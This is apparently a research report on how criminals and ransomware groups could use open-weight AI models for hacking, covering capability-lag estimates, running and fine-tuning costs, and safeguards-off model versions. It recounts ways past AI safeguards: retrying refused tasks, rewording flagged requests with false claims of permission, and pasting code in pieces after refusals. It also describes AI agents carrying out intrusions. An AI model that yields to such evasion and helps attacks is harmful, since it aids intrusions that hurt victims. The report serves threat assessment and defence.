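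DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the narrower hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

A criminal who paid for Moonshot's own Kimi service to avoid American monitoring might still have had their requests read by Anthropic, because Moonshot secretly forwarded some requests to Claude.

Companies that rent out GPUs know who is paying and how much data goes in and out, but they don't normally read what customers type into a model. They may learn about an attack only when a victim complains or the police contact them. The criminal then loses the server but can load the same weights onto another one.

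Someone who runs a model at home avoids all of this. Buying a gaming card looks like any other purchase, and no company has a record of the requests. Police who seize the computer may still find the requests stored on it, and the attack itself can leave evidence on the victim's network. Running the model at home also limits the criminal to a small one, unless they can afford a server.

### Money, hardware or skill

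Cost rarely stops a petty criminal from using an open-weight model. An OC1 attacker could pay for hundreds of long runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about twenty with GLM-5.2. Attackers who hijack other people's servers avoid this expense.

The cost of hardware is an obstacle only to a criminal who wants both a large model and complete privacy. Others can use a smaller model or trust a hosting company. Spending more on hardware also wouldn't give a criminal a frontier model, since even Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models in the joint British and American tests.

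Criminals are probably limited most by the skill needed to run an agent well, as the failures that García-Carrasco and colleagues recorded show. In almost every run they examined, the model correctly identified the flaw, but it often failed because it then made a mistake in the file meant to trigger the crash.

One task involved a flaw in GraphicsMagick, a program that processes images. To crash the program, the model had to submit a file that started with a particular byte. In 13 of the 36 runs it never got that byte right, and all 13 failed. In one of them the model submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte. In another run, the model noticed the mistake before its 28th attempt, corrected it and succeeded. A person who knew the file format could have spotted the problem in minutes, while a beginner would have seen only that the program hadn't crashed.

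Seventeen of the 360 runs failed because a command never finished and the agent kept waiting for it. An experienced operator would set a time limit on such commands.

Skilled users can also get more out of the same models by combining them. In Lebovic's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 tended to succeed on different scenarios, and taking the better result for each scenario matched Claude Opus 4.7 at a fraction of its cost. AISI believes its own results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't tune its setup for them.

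This limit may not last. García-Carrasco and colleagues used a ready-made agent program and the benchmark's standard instructions, and their best model still solved two-thirds of the hard runs. If someone packages a well-designed agent with good attack tools, a beginner could use an expert's work without understanding it. Some criminals are already building such tools, including the agent that Symantec caught.

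More skill would not make up for every weakness in the model. On AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking ability for the next step or lost track of a long plan. An expert might help it past that point, but a petty criminal who depends on the model for expertise would probably be stuck there.

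## How long frontier hacking ability takes to become downloadable

Even a petty criminal can afford to run the best open-weight models, so the quality of those models largely determines what the criminal can do without a developer watching. The best closed models have always been better at hacking, but each strong open-weight release matches a closed model from some months before. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

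Until a model with this ability can be downloaded, a criminal can use the ability only through a closed service with safeguards. After that, anyone can use it without those safeguards.

### Measuring the lag

Testers give an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, then subtract the dates:

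lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model that matched it

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores when it came out 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* calculates this lag at many score levels across 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On most benchmarks, it measures the time from when a closed model first passes each five-point mark to when an open-weight model does.

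The result gives the age of the ability that people can download now. Today's best closed model may stay ahead for a longer or shorter time. That age also grows until somebody publishes the weights of a better model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind.

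### AISI's July 2026 study

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. Each looked like it might be the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

Seventy of the tasks each tested a narrow skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking cryptography or figuring out how a program works without its source code. AISI graded them by the experience a person would usually need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

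At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network on which GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of 32. The network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

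AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than that summary suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hacking model even at release, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier there. A criminal who chooses V4-Pro for its low price therefore gets hacking ability further behind the frontier than one who pays more for GLM-5.2.

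AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges. The ranges also have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The token limit on the narrow tasks seems to matter less. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models were still the closest matches. The apparent narrowing of the gap since 2025 is less certain because it depends on only two new models.

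The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the lag at four months for GLM-5.2, using different tasks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 65.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 70.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026 and made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

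### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released later in July, repeated them only in part. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent on ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test on which K3 trailed the leading US models badly. The score is the share of milestones a model passes, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program up to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the 41 flaws.

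K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the range in one of its ten runs. Anyone can therefore download a model that, once given a way in, will occasionally take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed the range in six and seven runs out of ten.

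The joint test did not estimate the lag in months. One completed run would be a poor basis for an estimate, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries hasn't matched one that succeeds in most of them. The ExploitBench scores give a rough minimum for that lag. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent in CAISI's own tests that July, so K3 was probably at least three months behind at developing exploits. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since CAISI's tests gave GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent rather than 24.

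Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer to the frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports on three new ranges with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

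Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October, a lag of about four months, and published the weights on 4 November, a lag of about five. The later date is the better measure of the lag for criminals, because until then Moonshot could still monitor and ban them.

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while downloadable models have become better at hacking. As far as these ranges can show, the large jumps of spring 2026 did not leave open-weight models further behind for long.

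### Why estimates run from two months to ten

Published estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, partly because of who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with closed models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's (2026) tests put it about eight months behind.

CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The chance that a model solves a task is:

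p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 400 points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4-Pro's. The closest match for V4-Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

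DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list beforehand and included some private tasks. This probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may train on public test questions by accident, or deliberately train on similar tasks, and either raises a model's score more than its ability.

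The estimate from private benchmarks could also be too high. To keep their questions secret, researchers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and some of these companies run the models badly. Developers of closed models have also seen parts of a few supposedly private benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI funded one set of mathematics problems and has access to most of it.

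Most of these tests measure general ability, which can be a poor guide to hacking ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own indexes, found a longer lag in hacking. It puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, but Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. K3.1 Pro also lags further in hacking, at about two months behind on Raschka's general comparison and five on AISI's ranges.

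Training data may explain why some models hack better than their general scores suggest and others hack worse. Heavy training on code and security puzzles could improve a model's hacking more than its general ability, while distilling a closed model whose safeguards block hacking answers could leave the new model weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

Testers also put different amounts of effort into different models. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, which may have made the lag look slightly longer than it is. Small adjustments can change scores. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards off but their trained-in refusals active. If those models refused some hacking tasks, their scores were too low and the lag looked shorter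 than it is.

All the estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, although its developer has usually had it for some time already. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer finishes a model in March, lends it to a government in April and releases it in June, a criminal who can download an equally capable model in November is five months behind the public but seven behind the government. The published lag is therefore the minimum gap between a state and criminals whenever the state gets models early.

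### When GPT-6 Astra's ability might become downloadable

Defenders can treat the lag as the time they have to prepare before a hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the date by which people could download a model that hacks as well depends on which lag defenders assume.

| Basis for the lag | Lag | When Astra's ability would be downloadable |
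|---|---|---|
| AISI's July study | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
| AISI's December test, counted to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights | 5 months | February 2027 |
| Barry's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |
| CAISI's general estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months | May 2027 |
| AISI's internal tests of models from 2025 | 6 to 10 months | March to July 2027 |

February 2027 is the best single guess, because it comes from the most recent hacking test and measures the delay until people could download the model. But a hospital or power company that prepares a few months too early loses much less than one that prepares too late, so January is a more sensible deadline.

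These dates assume that the lag stays about the same, but researchers disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026 and then roughly held. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. It also found that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. That seems unlikely, since it requires that closed developers not speed up, but Mozilla's finding is a reason not to assume a longer lag than AISI's.

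Astra might also be harder to match than Mythos 5 was. The lag depends on how quickly other developers can repeat a particular advance, which nobody knows until they have done it. Criminals might be able to download a model that matches Astra at one kind of work months before one that matches it at another. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on narrow tasks than on a long attack, whereas K3 completed a long attack but failed to produce a single full browser exploit.

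The projection also depends on someone publishing the weights. Few companies make open-weight models near the frontier, and if the leading one kept its next model closed, the lag could grow by months. US export controls could slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to chips. Governments could also ban publication, though Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

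The date would come sooner if someone stole Astra's weights and posted them online, which would cut the lag to zero for the rest of the horizon. A skilled team could also match Astra's results on some tasks with a weaker model by giving it better tools or combining it with other models. Once an open-weight model is published, criminals wouldn't have to wait long to use it, because hosting companies can offer it as soon as they have it running.

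### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to lengthen the lag by publishing a model that is worse at hacking than it could have been. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, in which a developer refines a model after its initial training on a huge body of data. Much of this was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

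Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice with the software's usual protections switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81 per cent.

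Moonshot's cuts doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate on exploit tasks from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still solved 81 per cent of them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, so a criminal who wanted the abilities that Moonshot removed could use that model instead.

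The effect may be even less certain. All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved, though they would also fit 42 tasks or another multiple of 21. If there were only 21, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance.

Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight model to extend the overall frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this because the test is private. AISI's result provides some independent support, since the closed model that K3.1 Pro matched was five months old when the weights came out. But AISI tested network attacks rather than the exploit-writing that Moonshot measured.

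It is also unclear how long the removal will last, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Restoring a missing skill is harder than removing a refusal, because a model that never learned a technique needs examples of it. Reinforcement learning also needs working practice targets and a way to check whether each attempt succeeded.

Neither obstacle would be very hard for a state to overcome, because it could train the model on its own exploits and on puzzles like those Zhipu built from public records of software flaws. K3.1 Pro already programs well and solves most of Moonshot's exploit tasks, so the training would only have to teach it the rest. Moonshot compared a model trained with the attack data to one trained without it, but this comparison does not show how quickly fine-tuning would close the gap.

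A petty criminal would struggle with this more, because training a model of nearly three trillion parameters takes many data-centre chips and considerable skill. But if a university, a security company or a better-funded gang restored the ability and posted the new weights, every criminal could download them. Removing data probably delays the least capable attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how soon somebody publishes a restored version.

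### Does withholding a model buy useful time?

A developer that keeps its weights private or restricts a model to vetted users also delays wider access to the model's capabilities. Critics argue that a delay of a few months does little good. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing systems. Uren expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

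Uren's main evidence is the case of a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS could study the case because he had left his files, including his CV, on a hacked server. He often gave the models only vague instructions, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every flag by rewording his request.

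Both models had since fallen behind the frontier, and Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. Nobody tested that, and small Qwen models still fail at many harder tasks. But the case shows that an unskilled attacker can do serious damage with a model well below the frontier. Downloadable models are, in effect, already good enough for attacks on poorly defended companies, so the lag matters for the harder targets that only the newest models can break into.

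*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. In Commey's mathematical model, capable attackers such as states find a substitute at a constant rate λ, by stealing, distilling or building one. The chance that they still lack a substitute after time t is e^(−λt), and publishing the weights then would help them only in that case.

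Commey's baseline assumes that capable attackers get a substitute for a withheld model at a rate (λ) of 0.95 a year, so they wait a little over a year on average. At that rate, about a third of them would have a substitute after five months. Opportunistic criminals have almost no way to get one, so their λ is close to zero and nearly all of them would still be without a substitute by then. Both rates are assumptions, but their ordering is plausible. Withholding a model mainly delays petty criminals and has much less effect on a state that can steal a model or train its own.

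Withholding a model also delays defenders. In the baseline, defenders who are shut out find substitutes at a rate of 0.7 a year, more slowly than capable attackers do. Withholding can therefore give a state an advantage over the organisations it attacks. Programmes such as Glasswing try to avoid this by giving chosen defenders the model first.

An early start of this kind helps only if the defenders finish their work before capable attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and the head start lasts for a time τ, Commey's assumptions give the probability that they finish first:

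P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

AISI measured a lag of about five months for K3.1 Pro. With a five-month head start and the same λ of 0.95, defenders who need three months on average to find and fix their flaws would finish in time in about 71 per cent of cases. Those who need a year on average would finish in time in about 29 per cent of cases.

Uren is therefore right that no developer can keep an ability from criminals for good, but a five-month delay can still help defenders who work quickly. A large software company can find and patch many flaws in that time. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year probably can't install all the patches before criminals can download a model that exploits the flaws.

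## Ransomware groups between states and petty criminals

A large ransomware group fits neither category in Commey's model, which divides attackers into capable ones, such as states, and opportunistic criminals. Such a group can't train a frontier model and would struggle to steal one. But once somebody publishes a model's weights, the group can afford to run the model on a private server for months and to hire someone to modify it. A petty criminal could rent such a server for a few days at most.

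RAND's OC3 tier, with ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million per operation, describes ransomware groups fairly well. An assessor who tests only for states and petty criminals would miss these groups, which do a lot of the damage. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* found that ten groups accounted for 71.1 per cent of the victims named on leak sites, where gangs threaten to publish stolen data.

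### Operators, affiliates and access brokers

A ransomware operation usually has a core team of operators and a looser network of affiliates. The operators write the malware, recruit people and run the leak site. The affiliates break into victims' networks, spread the malware and usually negotiate the ransom. They pay the operators either a fee or a share of each ransom.

Many affiliates buy access to companies from initial access brokers, who break in and sell the access to any buyer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that brokers received about $14 million in 2025. Other suppliers rent out servers or loaders, which are programs that install further malware on a victim's machine. *Ransomware Under Pressure*, by Google's threat researchers Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026), says this market has made it easier for newcomers to start.

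An affiliate with OC2-level resources can therefore attack with tools that took an OC3 group years to build. Affiliates also change groups easily. When police disrupt one group, the surviving groups take in its affiliates. Check Point Research counted 71 active groups in early 2026, down from 85 in the third quarter of 2025.

### What the Conti and Black Basta leaks reveal

Much of the detail about how these groups work comes from two leaks. In February 2022, someone published the internal chats of Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups, after it sided with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. In *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) count 168,740 messages from 450 user IDs over twenty months, though one person may have used several IDs. At least half of the IDs wrote to no more than two others. Turnover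 was among these peripheral members rather than the busiest ones.

Conti resembled a software company, with departments for coding, testing and human resources, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group*. It recruited on ordinary job sites, and some employees didn't know what their employer did. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. One manager listed 81 positions with a monthly payroll of $146,294, an average of about $1,800 per position.

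In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) traced Conti's Bitcoin payments and found $77.9 million in income and $31.2 million in expenses, mostly salaries. Affiliates took most of each ransom, so the difference was not all profit. Where the researchers could see how Conti split a payment, it most often kept 20 per cent. At that rate, its share of the traced income would have been about $15.6 million, half of what it spent. Conti probably received many ransoms that the researchers could not trace, since the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $180 million in 2021 alone.

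In February 2025, a Telegram user published about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a group with roots in Conti. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya et al., 2025) describes a strict hierarchy under a leader known as GG. The group had reportedly extorted more than $100 million. Its members followed security news closely. They mentioned 27 software flaws that became public during the period the messages cover, 14 of them within a week of disclosure. The group also exploited at least one Windows flaw before Microsoft released a patch.

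Black Basta paid its best developers far more than Conti's ordinary staff earned. According to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, the group's main coder received 10 per cent of ransoms. GG offered another developer 5 per cent to write new ransomware, plus a $100,000 bonus from the first victim.

Chainalysis tracked about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, but expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that only 28 per cent of victims paid, a record low. The median payment in Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* was $769,000. On an 80–20 split, a payment of that size would give the affiliate about $615,000 and the operators about $154,000.

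If the ten largest groups took 71 per cent of $900 million, they would average about $64 million each, and the operators would keep about $13 million of that. This estimate is crude because leak sites mostly list victims who haven't paid, but it suggests a leading group could spend $1 million on AI in a year without risking its business.

### What $1 million would buy

A ransomware group that wants its own version of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model with known running costs, could rent a server with eight B300 chips, which can hold the whole model. The server costs about $87 an hour at the chip rents EconoTimes reported for late November 2026. A hosted run of 100 million tokens costs about $56 at Moonshot's July prices.

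Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model. The method that needs less memory leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Four B300 servers have about 9.2 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves room for the adapter and the training text. A week on four servers would cost about $58,000.

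Neither leak includes a salary for an AI engineer. The example below assumes $150,000 a year, about six times the top of Conti's usual pay range.

| Purchase | Share of a mixed $1 million budget | What the full $1 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Private server running Kimi K3 | Six months, $380,000 | Almost 16 months |
| Week-long adapter training runs | Five runs, $292,000 | 17 runs |
| Hosted Kimi K3 | About 3,200 runs of 100 million tokens, $178,000 | About 17,900 runs |
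| Engineer | One year, $150,000 | Nearly seven years |

The group could therefore run the model privately for its sensitive work, use a hosting company for the rest, and still afford several attempts at improving it. Retraining every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, so the group would need at least 20 servers. One week would cost about $292,000, as much as all five adapter runs. But a week on a single H100, which is enough to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, costs only about $460.

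The budget covers computing and one salary, but the group would also need training examples. It already has some, such as records of past break-ins and the manuals it writes for affiliates. A project as large as the national ones Woodward and Rogoyski describe would probably exceed the budget.

Ransomware groups cannot afford to train a frontier model. A single training run may soon cost $1 billion, which is more than the total ransomware payments Chainalysis expects to find for 2025.

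No developer would knowingly sell a ransomware group a model that rarely refuses. The group could try to get one through a front company, perhaps staffed by unsuspecting people hired through job sites, but the developer would probably detect the misuse through monitoring and soon cut off access. Gray and colleagues found no sign that Conti used front companies.

### What ransomware crews have done with AI

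The documented uses are much more modest. GG bought ChatGPT accounts on an online marketplace and shared some of the logins with colleagues. Another member of Black Basta connected to a victim's computer while its owner was using it. When the owner noticed, the member had ChatGPT write a message about a routine technical inspection, and the owner calmed down.

Members also used ChatGPT to fix a program that wouldn't run on some machines, and one planned to use OpenAI's API to automate the search for employees' contact details. When security software began to detect some of the group's malware, GG told a coder to have ChatGPT rewrite it in another programming language. GG told the coder to paste in the code a piece at a time if ChatGPT refused.

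In 2024, Black Basta had offices, experienced programmers and plenty of money, but it still relied on the same consumer product as everyone else.

Other groups have let AI write more of their code, with mixed results. FunkSec acknowledged using AI for parts of its software. CSIS reports that the group's ransomware, FunkLocker, has encryption flaws typical of code from WormGPT.

By 2026, affiliates were using AI agents. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida group had left open to the internet. The affiliate used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, for reconnaissance and to build tools. A person chose the targets and approved sensitive steps. At the end of a session, the agent's progress was saved to a file that the affiliate could paste into the next session to avoid starting again.

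The agent let the affiliate try many things, most of which failed. One scan covered hundreds of thousands of British web addresses without a confirmed hit. The successful break-ins came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program.

Several similar cases came to light in the same few months:

- SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) reports on AI-driven attack servers run by affiliates of those two groups.
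- The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes AI workflows with human approval that targeted an estimated 62 organisations.
- Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, analyses an attack in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest.

An attack called JadePuffer went further, because a language model ran all of it. But Cawley (2026) reported in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* that the attack lost the data it had encrypted. That is a serious failing in ransomware, since victims have little reason to pay for files they won't get back.

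None of these cases shows a ransomware group fine-tuning a model or running one of the largest open-weight models on its own servers. OpenCode works with both commercial and downloaded models, so finding it on a server doesn't reveal which kind the attacker used. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* gives the clearest sign of a change. It reports that attackers are increasingly interested in fine-tuned models that run locally, though SentinelOne has seen no fundamentally new kind of attack.

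Researchers learned about several of these affiliates because the affiliates had left their servers exposed. A careful core team with a private model would be much harder to find, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no group has a private model.

### Why a group that could afford a model might not build one

Ransomware groups already have methods that work. CSIS notes that 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many attackers log in with a stolen password. Access is also cheap. Brokers who sell it received $14 million in 2025, less than 2 per cent of that year's ransom payments. A model that only found ways into networks would therefore save the groups very little money.

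Labour is cheap too. The $380,000 for six months of a private Kimi K3 server would have paid about 32 Conti employees $2,000 a month over the same period. Operators also have little reason to make affiliates more efficient. Affiliates work on commission, so they bear most of the wasted effort when an attack fails, and operators can turn to other affiliates.

Black Basta built some of its tools and rented others. It spent two years developing Breaker, a program for controlling machines it had broken into, and a year on a loader called Pikabot. But when the seller of another loader, DarkGate, wanted $1 million for a year of exclusive use, Black Basta rented it for a few months at a time instead. It also rented the IcedID loader for about $4,000 a month. A group like this might develop its own model, but it would have less reason to if it could rent a good one.

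Police can also find custom infrastructure. They have shut down AVCheck, where Black Basta tested whether antivirus software would detect its malware, and a service that disguised the malware. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that such suppliers are easier to disrupt than the ransomware groups themselves. After Black Basta attacked a large American hospital network in 2024, GG feared an investigation and ordered the group to replace its SIM cards and servers. A private model would be easier to restore after such a purge than most infrastructure, because the group could keep a copy of the adapter and load it onto another rented server.

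A ransomware group's members may be a bigger threat to its private model than the police. In 2021, a disgruntled affiliate leaked Conti's training manuals. If operators let affiliates download a modified model, one of them could publish it, making it available to petty criminals. Operators could avoid this by keeping the weights on their own server and letting affiliates send requests to it, but police could seize the server.

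Some of these reasons are getting weaker. Groups claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 while total payments fell, so they are working harder for less money. This makes an agent that reduces the labour in each attack more valuable. The largest groups have also increased their share of victims, from 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 71.1 per cent in early 2026, and can spread the cost of a model over more attacks.

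Competition for affiliates could also push a group to invest in a private hacking model, since a good one could attract them. In 2024, GG said that people were asking for Black Basta's software every day because nobody trusted its rival LockBit anymore.

Ransomware groups may first use private models to search stolen files rather than to break into networks. Arete (2026), a company that responds to ransomware attacks, found that groups seem increasingly to use AI to find information in stolen files that would embarrass or harm the victim. These searches involve huge amounts of text, and a group that sends it to a commercial service reveals the victim's identity to the provider. An unmodified open-weight model on a rented server would do the job well enough.

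Stronger safeguards on commercial models would give groups another reason to switch away from them. GG's trick of pasting in code one piece at a time is less likely to work on a service that tracks risk across a whole account.

### Gangs that states tolerate, and states that steal

The boundary between a large gang and a state is often unclear. Some governments protect criminals from foreign police, and Lohn notes that these governments may also direct or influence them.

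GG told a colleague that Russian authorities had flown to get him out after his arrest abroad in June 2024, and that someone at a very high level had approved it. He may have been boasting, but he did go silent for about two weeks around the time of the arrest before returning to work. His protection seems to have been conditional. A colleague warned him that the FSB, Russia's security service, was looking for him over an attack on a "friendly" country. GG replied that the group occasionally probed China but never locked anything there.

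A government can protect a ransomware gang without giving it access to state AI models. It would have good reason to withhold them, since leakers have published the internal chats of both Conti and Black Basta. An agency could instead give the gang only what a model produced, such as a working exploit. The gang's attacks would then benefit from the state's AI even though the gang had never used it.

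State hackers who moonlight for criminals create a similar problem on a smaller scale. They bring skills and perhaps an exploit or two. Copying a model of more than a terabyte out of a secure network would be much harder, but a small adapter for a public model would fit on a memory stick.

Criminals and states also share suppliers. Chainalysis found both using the same malware loaders and the same "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints about their customers. If one of these suppliers began to offer a model modified for hacking, both could rent it.

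North Korea's government hackers also act as criminals, stealing money to fund the state. CSIS estimates that they took about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than twice what all ransomware groups together are thought to have collected. They could easily spend $1 million on a modified open-weight model, and could even afford a frontier training run if they could get the chips and the government could spare the money.

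In publicly reported cases, ransomware groups have mostly used commercial chatbots. According to CSIS, CrowdStrike lists both North Korea and the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations, among the attackers likely to gain most from AI. The two could probably run much the same models today. That would change if one of them stole the weights of a frontier model, which North Korea's hackers are much better placed to attempt than Akira.

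## Safeguards-off and helpful-only models as stand-ins for state access

Outside testers can't access intelligence agencies' private models, so they usually test a commercial frontier model with some safeguards removed and treat the result as a guide to what a state could do. How good a guide it is depends on which safeguards they removed and on what the state has that the testers don't.

### Five versions of one model

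An evaluator might work with any of five versions of a model.

| Version | How the developer or tester makes it | Refusals that remain | Ability it can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | Leaves everything on | Trained refusals, filters and account restrictions | Most help with openly offensive work |
| Safeguards-off configuration | Keeps the weights but switches off the external filters | Trained refusals | Anything the model has learned to decline |
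| Early pre-mitigation checkpoint | Saves a copy of the weights before refusal training | Usually few | Skills the model learns later |
| Helpful-only model | Leaves out refusal training or trains it away | Almost none | Skills that need more training to bring out |
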